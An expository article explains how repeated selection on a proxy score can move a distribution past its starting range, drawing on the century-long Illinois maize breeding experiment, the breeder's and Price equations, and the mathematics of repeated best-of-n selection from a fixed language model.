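# Repeated selection on a proxy score: how it moves a distribution past its original range

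## What it means for selection to move a distribution

Repeated selection on a score means measuring every member of a population, keeping the highest scorers and raising the next population from them. Breeders have long used it on crops and livestock. It can move a population's average past the highest-scoring individual found at the start. In 1896 the Illinois Agricultural Experiment Station began breeding maize for oil from 163 ears, which averaged 4.70% oil with a maximum of 6.02% (Smith 1908, *Ten Generations of Corn Breeding*). Each year the station planted the oiliest ears and selected again from the crop. By the hundredth generation the strain averaged 22.4% oil (Dudley 2007, *From Means to QTL*).

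Developers of language models do something similar. They draw several answers to a question from a model, rate them automatically and keep the best. Some then train the model on the answers they kept. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) cites Llama 2, a model from Meta, as an example. Developers also select among saved copies of a model, or among the instructions they give it. Repeating this selection round after round may move the average output past everything the first model produced, as happened with the oil content. The selection rule is nearly identical in all these cases, so it cannot determine whether this happens. That depends far more on where new variation comes from between rounds.

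### The terms

The *proxy score* is the measured number used for selection, and the *target* is the quality people want it to represent. When a developer keeps the answers that an automatic rater scores highest, the rating is the proxy score and the answer's usefulness to the person who asked is the target. The geneticist George Price gave an older example in *The Nature of Selection* (Price, 1995), an essay written in about 1971 and published in a journal after his death. In it, a prospector picks mineral samples by the gold he can see, in rock where silver tends to accompany gold. This also raises the silver content of his collection, so gold would be his proxy if silver were his target.

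A *round* is one cycle of generating candidates, selecting among them and producing the next set from those kept. In the maize work a round was one growing season, and breeders call it a generation.

The *selection differential* of a round is the mean score of the kept candidates minus the mean of all candidates. The *response* is the change in the population mean from one round to the next. The Illinois station also bred a strain for protein. *The Mean and Variability as Affected by Continuous Selection for Composition* (Winter, 1929) reports that in the first year the chosen seed ears averaged 12.54% protein, against 10.92% for all 163 ears, so the selection differential was 1.62 percentage points. The crop grown from the chosen ears averaged 11.10%, by Smith's figures, so the response was 0.18 points, about a ninth of the differential.

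*Best-of-n* means drawing n candidates and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. For example, a developer who samples four answers and shows the user only the highest-scoring one is using best-of-4. A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. A team that saves a checkpoint every thousand steps and releases the one with the best test result is selecting among checkpoints.

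*KL divergence* measures how far one distribution has moved from another, in nats. It is the average, over the new distribution, of the natural logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one. Beirami and colleagues use a toy model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Under best-of-4, the worse answer is selected only if all four draws produce it, which has a probability of 1/16. The better answer's probability therefore rises from 1/2 to 15/16, and the KL divergence is 0.46 nats.

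### Past the sample or past the possible

"Beyond the original range" can mean beyond the sample range or beyond the support, and confusing the two leads to bad arguments about selection. The *sample range* runs from the lowest to the highest score in a finite sample from the starting distribution. For oil in the founding ears, it ran from 3.84% to 6.02%. The *support* is every score to which the starting distribution gives a probability above zero.

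A distribution's support can extend far beyond the range of any realistic sample. In a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), a score above 5 turns up about 3 times in 10 million draws. The highest of a thousand draws is typically a little over 3, and even a million draws have only about a one in four chance of including a score above 5. A score above 10 has a probability of roughly 8 in 10²⁴, but it is still within the support because the normal curve never reaches zero. If selection raised a population's average to 10, its typical scores would be far above those in any realistic sample from the original distribution, even though that distribution never ruled them out.

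Some distributions can produce only a limited set of outputs. A program that picks its reply from ten stored sentences has a support of ten sentences, and selecting among them can't produce an eleventh. Language models are usually different because they compute the probability of each next fragment of text with the softmax, a formula whose values are never exactly zero. Unless the developer cuts off unlikely fragments at sampling time, any text up to the length limit has some probability, including proofs and programs that nobody will ever see the model produce. Since the model could already have written nearly any text, it is more useful to ask how often it would have written a particular one.

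The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old stays finite when selection only makes rare but possible outputs more common. It becomes infinite if the new distribution gives any probability to an output outside the old support, because the calculation then divides by an old probability of zero.

Price drew a related distinction between two processes called selection. In what he called subset selection, somebody picks out part of an existing set, as a shopper picks apples. Darwinian selection produces a set of offspring, which are new entities and may differ from their parents in many ways. Subset selection can never take the average past the best item already in the set. If the Illinois station had kept choosing among its original 163 ears, the highest average it could have reached was 6.02%, the value of the best single ear. After ten generations of replanting, the strain's average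 was 7.37%.

### What a cumulative process needs

Gains from successive rounds add up only if the process has variation, selection and transmission. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) describes the biologist Richard Lewontin's statement of these conditions as perhaps the most commonly cited summary of its kind. In the version in *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970), individuals differ in form and behaviour, these differences go with different rates of survival and reproduction, and parents resemble their offspring in how much each contributes to future generations.

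These conditions don't require genes. Lewontin pointed out that a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents through Mendelian inheritance or through culture. The candidates don't have to be alive either. One of his examples is an experiment in which Sol Spiegelman's group put an RNA molecule in a test tube with raw materials and a copying enzyme. The enzyme's occasional errors produced some molecules that replicated faster than the original under the conditions in the tube, and these came to dominate the mixture. In the presence of a chemical that slows copying, one resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original took 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so there was no difference in rate for selection to act on.

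The conditions help identify what a given procedure lacks. A developer who samples four answers from a model, shows the best and discards the rest has variation and selection but no transmission, because tomorrow's answers will come from the same model as today's. Training the model on the winning answers adds transmission, at least in part. The third condition is also simpler for selection on a proxy score than in nature. The breeder or developer uses the score to choose which parents reproduce, so it is enough that high-scoring parents tend to have high-scoring offspring.

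Lewontin qualified his claim about the three conditions, writing that a population will undergo evolutionary change "while they hold". A population that meets all three in the first round may not meet them in the fifth, because removing low scorers can use up the differences on which selection acts.

### The Price equation

A short formula splits any change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to transmission. George Price introduced it in *Selection and Covariance* (1970) as an application of a mathematical treatment of selection in general. In words, the change in the mean of a trait equals the covariance between reproduction and the trait, plus the average change in the trait between parents and offspring. Covariance here is a measure of how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. In symbols, which Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a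 universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, sets out with a different letter for the trait:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here z is a parent's trait value, and z̄ is the mean of z over the population. The relative fitness w is the parent's share of the next population divided by its share of the present one, so w averages 1. Δz is the mean trait value of a parent's offspring minus the parent's own value, and E is the average over all parents.

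The derivation takes only a few lines. Let parent i make up a fraction q of the present population, and let its offspring make up a fraction q′ of the next. The old mean is the sum of qz over all parents, and the new mean is the sum of q′z′, where z′ is the average trait of that parent's offspring. Subtract one from the other, then add and take away q′z:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \sum_i (q'_i - q_i)\,z_i + \sum_i q'_i\,(z'_i - z_i)$$

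In the first sum the parents keep their trait values and only their shares change. Since q′ equals wq, this sum is the covariance of w and z. The second sum holds the new shares fixed and adds up the differences between parents and offspring.

When people keep some candidates, discard the others and let each survivor contribute equally, the covariance term is the selection differential. In the protein figures, selection contributed 1.62 points and the total change was 0.18, so the transmission term was −1.44. Most of the station's gain from choosing ears was gone by the next harvest. Some of that loss may not be a failure of inheritance, because the transmission term covers everything that made the crop differ from its parents, including weather. Smith found that a dry season raised the crop's protein content and a wet one lowered it.

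Frank calls the equation a notational description of change, and applies it to learning algorithms as well as to natural selection. It assumes nothing about how inheritance works, so it holds in every case, but this also limits what it can predict. If copying is perfect, Δz is zero for every parent, and repeated selection can raise the mean only as far as the highest score already present. To go further, at least some offspring must score higher than their parents, though the average offspring need not. Offspring that scatter evenly above and below their parents leave the second term at zero, yet they give the next round higher scores to select from. The equation for the mean does not include that scatter, so predicting what happens over ten rounds requires a separate calculation of the spread.

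### Best of four, ten times

In a simple artificial example, proxy scores start with a standard normal distribution. Each of ten rounds of selection repeatedly draws four candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score, until the kept candidates make up a full population. The only thing left to specify is how the kept candidates produce the next round's candidates.

The first round draws four candidates at a time from a standard normal distribution of scores and keeps the highest. A kept candidate scores below some value x only if all four did, so its chance of doing so is the original chance raised to the fourth power. Half of the original candidates score below 0, but only one in sixteen of those kept do. Across the whole distribution, the mean rises from 0 to 1.03, so the selection differential is 1.03 standard deviations. The variance (the square of the standard deviation)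 falls from 1 to 0.49. The KL divergence from the starting distribution is log 4 − 3/4, or 0.64 nats, which Beirami and colleagues prove is the most that best-of-4 can produce for a model with finitely many outputs.

Most of this movement comes from removing low scores. The top of the distribution changes little, because keeping the best of four makes any score at most four times as likely as before. The chance of a score above 5 rises from about 3 in 10 million to about 11 in 10 million, so an ordinary sample still contains none.

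The second round can therefore start about one standard deviation higher, but with half the variance. For a distribution of a given shape, the gain from best-of-4 is proportional to the standard deviation, which has dropped to 0.70. If the process that generates the next candidates restores the original spread, giving a normal distribution with mean 1.03 and standard deviation 1, the second round gains another 1.03. Otherwise, the gains shrink from this round on.

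## How breeding carries a population past its starting range

Mating restores part of the variance that selection removes, because each offspring receives a new combination of its parents' genes. But offspring usually keep only part of their parents' advantage, because some of the parents' high scores came from good soil or lucky measurements.

### The breeder's equation

A plant's score P is the sum of a *breeding value* A, the part that its genes pass on, and a remainder E, which covers soil, weather, measurement error and everything else that its offspring do not inherit. The expected score of a child is the average of its two parents' breeding values. Breeders can measure P but have to estimate A from it. If A and E are independent and follow normal distributions, parents with a score of P have an average breeding value of

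$$\bar{A}(P) = \mu + \frac{V_A}{V_P}\,(P - \mu)$$

Here μ is the population mean, V_A is the variance of breeding values and V_P is the variance of scores. The ratio V_A/V_P is the *heritability*, written h², which is the share of score variance that parents pass on. Averaging both sides over the parents that the breeder keeps turns the left side into the expected mean of the next generation, and turns P − μ into the selection differential S. Subtracting μ then gives the response:

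$$R = h^2 S$$

This is the breeder's equation. According to Barton, Etheridge and Véber's *The infinitesimal model* (2017), the animal breeder Jay Lush wrote it in its modern form in 1937.

Dudley reports that the Illinois high-oil maize gained 0.22 percentage points of oil per generation over the first nine generations. Its realized heritability (h²), the response divided by the selection differential (S), was 0.50. The seed ears must therefore have averaged about 0.44 points more oil than the crops they came from. At those rates, a crop averaging 4.70% oil supplies seed ears averaging 5.14%, and the next crop averages 4.92%. Half of the seed ears' advantage is lost in their offspring. In the Price equation, this loss is the transmission term, which here equals −(1 − h²)S.

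Breeders often write S as iσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and i is the number of standard deviations by which the chosen parents exceed the mean. The value of i is 1.03 for best-of-4 and 1.40 for keeping the top fifth. The equation becomes R = ih²σ, which applies to only one generation because selection can change both h² and σ. In the high-oil strain, realized heritability had dropped to 0.08 by generations 59 to 88. The strain was still gaining about 0.16 points a generation, so its seed ears must have averaged about 2 points above their crop. Oil content had become far more variable, which made up for most of the fall in heritability.

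### Why the average can pass every founder

Suppose 100 genes affect a score. Each gene has two variants, one that adds a point and one that adds nothing, and both are equally common among the founders. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each individual carries one copy of each gene, although maize plants and animals carry two. The founders' scores average 50, with a standard deviation of 5. An individual with the point-adding variant of every gene would score 100, ten standard deviations above the mean.

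A founder has all 100 favourable variants with a probability of 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 in 10³¹. The best of a million founders will typically have 73 or 74. The perfect genotype is within the support of the founding distribution, but nobody will ever find it in a founding population. Each variant it needs is still present in about half a million of those founders.

Mating brings these variants together. On average, two parents that each score 60 share 36 favourable variants, both lack another 16, and differ at the remaining 48 genes. A child inherits the shared 36 and has an even chance of getting the favourable variant at each of the 48. Its expected score is 60, the same as its parents', with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so roughly one child in six scores 64 or more. The highest possible score for a child of this pair is 84. A child can outscore both parents without any new mutation because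 reshuffling, which geneticists call *recombination*, gives it favourable variants that neither parent had together. Its own offspring can then combine these with variants from other founders.

The mean score can move a long way while each gene changes little. If selection raises every favourable variant from half of the population to three quarters, the mean rises to 75, above the best of the million founders. A quarter of the population still carries the unfavourable variant at any given gene, and the standard deviation that the genes can produce has fallen only from 5 to 4.3, so most of the variation remains for selection to act on.

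### The infinitesimal model

Breeders rarely know which genes affect a trait, or how many there are, but they can still predict the spread of the next generation with the *infinitesimal model*. In this model, the genetic values of two parents' offspring follow a normal distribution around the parents' average, with a variance that doesn't depend on the parents' own values. Inheritance approaches this pattern as the number of genes grows and the effect of each shrinks. Barton and colleagues prove that with M genes the error is of order 1/√M.

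For a large population that mates at random after selection, the model gives the genetic variance of the next generation as

$$V' = \tfrac{1}{2}V_s + \tfrac{1}{2}V_0$$

where V_s is the variance among the selected parents and V₀ is the variance in the founding population. The first term is the variance of the average of two randomly paired parents, which is half the variance of single parents. The second term comes from the reshuffling of genes within each family. It has to equal half the founding variance, because a large population that mates at random without selection keeps its variance, and the differences between families account for only half of it.

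The second term stays constant because selection on a very large number of genes hardly changes how common each gene's variants are, so two parents still differ at about as many genes as two founders did. The 100-gene example comes close to this at the start. On average, two founders differ at 50 genes, and two parents that score 60 differ at 48.

For all ten rounds of the running example, we assume that heritability is 1, so a score equals a breeding value, and that the population is large enough to ignore chance losses of variants. Best-of-4 selection leaves the parents with 0.49 of the population's variance, so each generation's variance is about 0.246 times the previous generation's plus 0.5. The gain per round is 1.03 times the standard deviation.

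| Generation | Variance before selection | Gain | Mean after selection and mating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 2.77 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 3.61 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 4.45 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 8.64 |

After ten generations, the mean score has risen by about 8.6 standard deviations of the founding population. Only about 3 founders in 10¹⁸ would score that high. If mating had restored the full spread in every generation, the mean would have risen by 10.3 standard deviations.

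Breeders call the early fall in variance the *Bulmer effect*, after Michael Bulmer, who analysed it in 1971. All the gene variants remain in the population. Parents can reach a high score through favourable variants at different genes, so high scorers with more than their share in one part of the genome tend to have fewer elsewhere. Their scores are therefore more alike than their genes. Mating breaks up half of this association each generation, and selection rebuilds it. From about the fourth generation the two processes balance, with best-of-4 selection cutting the variance from 0.66 to 0.33 and mating bringing it back to 0.66. If the breeder stopped selecting, the variance would climb to 0.83, then 0.92, and on towards 1, while the mean stayed the same.

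The calculation is approximate because it uses the normal-distribution values for best-of-4 in every generation. Turelli, in *Fisher's infinitesimal model*, separates the claim that values within each family are normally distributed from the stronger claim that values across the whole population are. The model guarantees only the first, and Barton and colleagues note that selection can push the population far from normal. The distortion is small here because, although the kept parents are slightly lopsided towards high scores, averaging two of them and adding the variation from reshuffling within families removes most of the asymmetry before the next selection.

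The finite number of genes matters more. If the same calculation is done for the 100 equal genes, with the reshuffling term shrinking as favourable variants become common, the mean reaches about 89 points after ten generations, a rise of 7.8 standard deviations. The tenth generation adds only 0.6 standard deviations.

### Populations without recombination

The physicist David MacKay compared sexual and asexual populations in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). In his model, a genome has G genes, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. In each generation, the population produces twice as many offspring as it has room for, and the fitter half survives.

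With recombination, the mean rises each generation by about 0.62 times the standard deviation that unassociated genes would produce. This constant follows from the infinitesimal recursion. Keeping the better half gives a selection intensity of 0.80 and leaves 36% of the variance, so the variance settles at 0.61 of its original level, and 0.80 times the square root of 0.61 is 0.62. With G genes, half of them good, the standard deviation is √G/2. The gain therefore grows in proportion to √G, from about 3 genes per generation when G is 100 to about 31 when G is 10,000.

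MacKay finds that a population whose only source of variation is mutation gains at most about one good gene per generation, however large G is. Suppose three quarters of the genes are already good. A random flip does harm three times out of four, so k flips lower an offspring's expected fitness by k/2, while the spread in fitness among offspring grows only as √k. Beyond a few flips, the average harm is greater than what selection can recover from the spread. With 10,000 genes, a sexual population can go from half of them good to nearly all good in about 250 generations, while an asexual population gaining one gene per generation needs about 5,000.

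Asexual lines also can't combine favourable mutations that arise separately. When two lines acquire different ones, one line eventually displaces the other and can gain the lost mutation only if it occurs again. Similarly, a developer who keeps or discards whole answers from a model can't merge the best parts of two.

MacKay's advantage of order √G assumes that every gene reshuffles independently, that gene effects add up, and that the population is large enough not to lose good variants by chance. Real chromosomes pass on neighbouring genes in blocks, which slows the mixing. Counting genes is also only one way to measure progress in bits. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a general limit on the information that selection can accumulate per generation, but they measure how far selection shapes the population as a whole,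 so their bits aren't interchangeable with MacKay's.

### The Illinois maize experiment

The Illinois experiment is an unusually long test of these ideas. Its founder, the chemist Cyril Hopkins, raised four strains from the original ears, selecting for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. Smith records that Hopkins planted the 24 highest ears for each high strain and the 12 lowest for each low strain. Each strain had an isolated plot to keep out pollen from other maize, and every seed ear had its own row. Leng (1961), in *Predicted and actual responses during long-term selection for chemical composition in maize*, reports that the station analysed 120 ears per strain in most of the first 28 generations and 60 after that, and with minor exceptions kept a fifth of them as seed.

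Weather also changes a crop's composition, so a difference between two years proves little about heredity. Smith describes a direct test in which the station planted high-oil and low-oil kernels on opposite sides of the same hills in 1899, so that both grew in the same soil and weather. The ear from high-oil seed contained more oil in all but four of the 85 pairs compared. In the equivalent test for protein, the ear from high-protein seed contained more protein in all but 10 of 137 pairs.

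The averages for generation 10 below are from Smith. Those for generation 48, grown in 1947, are from Woodworth and Leng's *Illinois chemical strains*. The last row gives Leng's averages over generations 59 to 61.

| Generation | High oil (%) | Low oil (%) | High protein (%) | Low protein (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.70 | 4.70 | 10.92 | 10.92 |
| 10 | 7.37 | 2.66 | 14.26 | 8.64 |
| 48 | 13.45 | 0.76 | 19.24 | 5.11 |
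| 59–61 | 14.83 | 0.77 | 22.84 | 4.96 |

Both oil strains had moved outside the founders' sample range by generation 10. At generation 61 their averages were 14.06 percentage points apart, which Dudley gives as 34 times the original standard deviation. The gap between the protein strains was 19 times the original standard deviation for protein. The strains' averages lay beyond anything found in unselected maize. Dividing 14.06 by 34 gives a founding standard deviation for oil of about 0.41 points, so the high-oil strain had risen about 6.5 standard deviations in its first ten generations. That is close to the 7 expected from breeding only the top fifth each generation, with a heritability of 0.50 and a constant spread.

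In 1948, after 48 generations, the station began selecting part of each strain in the opposite direction to find out whether any usable variation was left. Woodworth and Leng report that in the high-oil strain, the ears chosen for continued selection averaged 14.61% oil and those for reverse selection 11.79%. The reversed branches of the high-oil, high-protein and low-protein strains responded within two generations, while the reversed low-oil branch barely moved at first but responded later. Heller (2018), in *Phenotypic Response to Selection for Protein in Maize Kernels*, reports that the reversed high-protein branch eventually fell as far as the original low-protein strain had. Nearly half a century of selection for high protein had evidently not eliminated the variants for low protein.

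The low strains did reach limits. Dudley found no progress in either after generation 76. According to Heller, the low-oil strain eventually had less oil than the analysis could detect, and both low strains germinated poorly. Leng had estimated that a maize embryo needs about 4 to 5% oil in the germ to stay alive. That would put the minimum for the whole kernel at around 0.4 or 0.5%, and further variation would not take a living strain much below it.

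Dudley reported in 2007 that the high strains still showed no sign of a limit. In trials that grew old and new generations side by side, the high-oil strain rose from 16.1% oil to 22.4% between generations 65 and 100, and the high-protein strain rose from 22.8% protein to 26.9% over nearly the same period. Heller's later record makes the absence of a limit look less certain. The high-protein strain's yearly averages show no upward trend from 1978 to 2017, and the high-oil strain was at 21.8% in 2000 and 20.6% in 2010, its last recorded generation.

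Side-by-side trials are better evidence than the yearly averages, which also reflect changes in weather and measuring instruments. In Heller's 2015 trial, the current high-protein seed did better than seed from 1964 but worse than seed from 2001. Floods had hit the newest plants hardest, so the comparison with 2001 is weak. Protein most likely kept rising until about 2000 and has since stalled.

If so, this limit differs from the one in the low strains. High-protein ears still vary as much as they did at almost any earlier time in the experiment, and they germinate well. The station also started two new reversed branches from generation 100. Both lost protein much faster than the high-protein strain did over the same years, although one may have accidentally crossed with an older reversed branch. The strain still has heritable variation that allows selection for lower protein, but breeders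 no longer manage to raise protein further.

### Failed forecasts

Leng checked breeders' past forecasts for the four strains. The breeders had extended each strain's trend line after generations 10, 28 and 50, and at least 9 of these 12 predictions were wrong. After generation 10, the geneticist Edward East expected every strain to level off soon, but three kept responding to selection. The low-protein strain hardly changed for some 20 generations, then began a long decline. The high-protein strain stopped rising at about generation 38, so the forecast after generation 50 was for no change, but the strain then gained 3.34 points in ten generations.

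Fertiliser may explain part of that last surprise. The station began adding nitrogen in generation 53, and Dudley reports that the response in the high-protein strain rose from 0.14 to 0.26 points a generation and realized heritability rose from 0.07 to 0.12. The extra nitrogen presumably let plants with high-protein variants express them, so selection could act on existing differences.

The breeder's equation predicted little better over ten generations at a time. Leng estimated heritability from each ten-generation period of selection and used it to predict the next, which gave 24 predictions. Fourteen were clearly too high, five were too low and five were reasonably accurate. This is a fair test of the equation as a long-range forecast, but not of its logic, because it predicts only the next generation and assumes that the current heritability is known.

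Leng made his most accurate forecast by projecting the size and oiliness of the germ separately, since the germ holds most of the kernel's oil. Extending the two trends from generation 40 to 60, he predicted 14.9% oil for the high-oil strain, close to the actual 14.8%. The breeder's equation had given 17.2%. Germ size was still responding to selection, but the oiliness of the germ had nearly stopped changing, and a forecast based on total oil alone could not account for this difference.

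### What ends a response and what prolongs it

Under the infinitesimal model, a large population keeps responding to selection indefinitely. Real breeding populations are small enough to lose variants by chance. When 12 ears supply the seed for a whole crop, some variants disappear because none of the 12 carries them, and this loss is called *drift*. Each generation, drift removes a fraction 1/(2Nₑ) of the genetic variance, where the *effective population size* Nₑ is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose variation at the same rate.

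If the response shrinks in step with the variance, the total response is the sum of a geometric series:

$$R_1\left[1 + \left(1-\tfrac{1}{2N_e}\right) + \left(1-\tfrac{1}{2N_e}\right)^2 + \dots\right] = 2N_eR_1$$

In 1960, the geneticist Alan Robertson showed that the total gain from selection is at most about twice the effective population size times the first generation's gain. A breeder with an effective population of 20 can therefore expect at most about 40 times the first generation's gain, with half of it arriving within about 28 generations. Keeping fewer parents increases the selection differential, and so the immediate gain, but lowers this limit. Populations will often stop short of the limit because selection also removes variants directly and a finite number of genes affect each trait.

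The high-oil maize went well past the limit. Dudley gives inbreeding coefficients above 0.8 for all four strains at generation 70, so drift should have removed more than 80% of the founding variation. That implies an effective population size of about 22 or less. With an early response of 0.22 points, the limit is about 44 × 0.22, or 9.7 points above the founding mean, which is 14.4% oil. The strain's oil content had passed that level by generation 61 and kept rising for decades. The inputs are rough, but the gap is too large for rounding to explain.

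Dudley's own explanation is that there were many favourable variants and each was rare at the start. Breeding data suggested at least 54 genes for oil, later 69, with the favourable variants at a frequency of only about 0.20 to 0.25 among the founders. A rare variant adds little to the variance at first and more as it becomes common, so the first generation's response understates the gain available. Starting with rare variants also puts the maximum further from the starting average. If the favourable variants in the 100-gene example start at a frequency of 0.2, the founders average 20 with a standard deviation of 4, and the perfect score is 20 standard deviations away instead of 10.

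Another possibility is *epistasis*, in which a gene's effect depends on which variants are present at other genes. As selection changes the genetic background, a gene that used to make no difference can start to matter, giving selection something new to act on. Dudley cites a chicken study in which one genetic region had a strong effect on one background and none on another. In the maize, crosses between high and low strains contained less oil than the average of their parents, and some crosses between high strains contained more. Epistasis fits both results, whereas simple dominance of low-oil variants would explain only the first.

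Bruce Walsh, a quantitative geneticist, argued that the response lasted too long to come from the founders' variants and must have involved new mutations. Mutation adds a little variance every generation, and drift removes a fixed share of the existing variance. The two balance when the variance is 2Nₑ times the amount mutation adds each generation, so a population that has lost all its founding variation can still respond slowly and indefinitely. Dudley objected that Walsh's calculation left out epistasis. The data don't show how much each source contributed, and all of them could have contributed at once.

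Natural selection can also stop a response while plenty of genetic variation remains. If the highest-scoring animals survive less often or have fewer young, they contribute less to the next generation than the breeder intended, and progress ends when that loss cancels the selection differential. Dairy cattle show some of this effect. Hill's *Estimation, effectiveness and opportunities of long term genetic improvement in animals* cites estimates that the fertility of dairy cows fell by about 1% a year as milk yields rose, and breeders have since given more weight to fertility.

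Decades of selection have made meat chickens several times heavier. Hill reports a trial in which Gerald Havenstein and colleagues raised a commercial strain from 2001 alongside a strain kept without selection since 1957. On the same modern feed, males of the 2001 strain weighed 2,903 grams at 42 days and males of the 1957 strain weighed 641 grams. On feed made to a 1957 recipe, they weighed 2,271 and 591 grams. Hill attributes about 80% of the overall improvement to genetic change. Mortality to 42 days, averaged over both feeds, was 3.6% in the modern strain and 2.1% in the old one. Comparison with an earlier trial indicates that body weight was still rising by more than 2% a year during the 1990s, after more than three decades of selection.

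## Repeated best-of-n from a fixed model

A language model with fixed weights has no counterpart to mating. Every draw comes from the same distribution, and best-of-n only decides which draws to keep. This is *reweighting*, which changes the probabilities of outputs that were already possible and adds no new ones. The starting distribution of scores therefore determines the effect of any number of rounds.

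### The best-of-n distribution

Let F(x) be the probability that one output has a proxy score of x or less. As with best-of-4, the selected output scores x or less only if all n draws do, so the cumulative distribution F becomes Fⁿ. If scores are continuous with density f, the density of the selected score is

$$f_n(x) = n\,F(x)^{n-1} f(x)$$

Best-of-n selection multiplies the probability of each output by nFⁿ⁻¹, where F is the output's percentile on the proxy score, written as a fraction. Under best-of-4, the median output becomes half as likely and an output at the 99th percentile 3.9 times as likely. No rule for choosing one of n draws can multiply an output's probability by more than n, because an output with probability p appears among the draws with probability at most np.

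The *win rate* is the chance that the selected output scores higher than a fresh one from the original model. Suppose somebody draws n + 1 outputs and compares the best of the first n with the last. Each of the n + 1 is equally likely to score highest, so the last one does with probability 1/(n + 1), and the win rate is n/(n + 1). For best-of-4 it is 80%, whatever the shape of the score distribution.

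The KL divergence doesn't depend on that shape either. Let U = F(x) be an output's quantile, the share of the original outputs that score no higher. Best-of-n multiplies the output's probability by nUⁿ⁻¹, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the selected outputs:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathrm{E}\left[\log\left(nU^{n-1}\right)\right] = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathrm{E}[\log U] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

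The last step holds because U has density nuⁿ⁻¹ among the selected outputs, which makes the average of log U equal to −1/n.

Text is discrete, so this formula gives only an upper bound on the KL divergence, as Beirami and colleagues proved. In their example with two equally likely answers, the KL divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, because selection can at most pick the better answer every time. The formula gives 3.6 nats for best-of-100. They prove a similar upper bound for the win rate. With two answers, and a tie counting as half a win, best-of-4 wins 72% of the time, while the bound is 80%.

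The formula is nearly exact when outputs rarely repeat among the n draws. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no single output has a probability above δ. A text of 100 fragments, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 8 in 10³¹, so the error for outputs this improbable is negligible even with a million draws. The error can be large for yes-or-no questions and short sums, where outputs often repeat.

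### Ten rounds as one large round

Suppose each new round draws from exactly the distribution that the previous round produced. The first round turns F into Fⁿ. The second does the same to its own starting distribution:

$$\left(F^{\,n}\right)^{n} = F^{\,n^2}$$

Applying best-of-n to a best-of-n distribution gives best-of-n², and k rounds of best-of-n are the same as one round of best-of-nᵏ. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses this result to train a model repeatedly towards the best of two or four outputs, without having to fix a large n in advance.

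Repeated best-of-n selection from a fixed model is equivalent to a single best-of-n selection from a larger sample. If 16 outputs are split into groups of four and the four group winners are then compared, the final winner is the best of the 16. Each further round multiplies the number of draws by four, so a single output selected after ten rounds requires 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, draws.

The table gives the results for scores that start as a standard normal distribution. The last column repeats the means for breeding under the infinitesimal model, with the same best-of-4 selection and perfect heritability.

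| Rounds | Equivalent to | Mean score | Standard deviation | KL from the start (nats) | Mean score with mating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best-of-4 | 1.03 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 2 | best-of-16 | 1.77 | 0.54 | 1.84 | 1.92 |
| 3 | best-of-64 | 2.34 | 0.45 | 3.17 | 2.77 |
| 4 | best-of-256 | 2.83 | 0.39 | 4.55 | 3.61 |
| 5 | best-of-1,024 | 3.25 | 0.35 | 5.93 | 4.45 |
| 10 | best-of-1,048,576 | 4.87 | 0.25 | 12.86 | 8.64 |

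Ten rounds move the mean by about 4.9 standard deviations, at a KL divergence of about 12.9 nats. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, by Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, gives formulas that cover up to 100 million draws. The means and standard deviations agree with these formulas to within about 0.01. A rule of thumb from tsvibt's *The power of selection* gives nearly the same shift. The best of a million draws is roughly a one-in-a-million score, which on a normal distribution is about 4.7 standard deviations above the mean.

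Mating accounts for the difference between the fixed model's 4.9 after ten rounds and the breeder's 8.6 after ten generations. The breeder's gain settles at 0.84 per generation, while the fixed model's gain falls to 0.74 in the second round and 0.28 in the tenth. It would take 29 rounds with the fixed model, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ draws for each final output, to match ten generations of breeding.

Comparing each round only with the previous one does not show how far the distribution has moved from the start. Every round in the table has a KL divergence of 0.64 nats from its predecessor and an 80% win rate against it. Adding these divergences over ten rounds gives 6.4 nats, half the true divergence from the starting distribution.

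### Why the gains shrink

On a normal distribution, the chance of scoring above x falls roughly as exp(−x²/2). The best of N draws tends to lie where about one draw in N would, so exp(−x²/2) is close to 1/N, and x is close to √(2 log N). Substituting N = nᵏ for k rounds of best-of-n gives

$$\sqrt{2k\log n}$$

The expected maximum of N standard normal draws is at most √(2 log N). For any positive t, the expected value of exp(t × maximum) is at most the sum of the expected values for the N separate draws, which is N exp(t²/2). Jensen's inequality then implies that the expected maximum is at most (log N)/t + t/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2 log N), where it equals √(2 log N).

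Because of the square root, going about twice as far takes four times as many rounds. Ten rounds of best-of-4 reach 4.9 standard deviations, and forty would reach about 10.3. The formula is a poor estimate for small N. It gives 1.67 for best-of-4, where the true value is 1.03, but is closer for ten rounds, where it gives 5.27 and the true value is 4.9. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, which compares a dozen approximations, finds this bound far too inaccurate for small samples.

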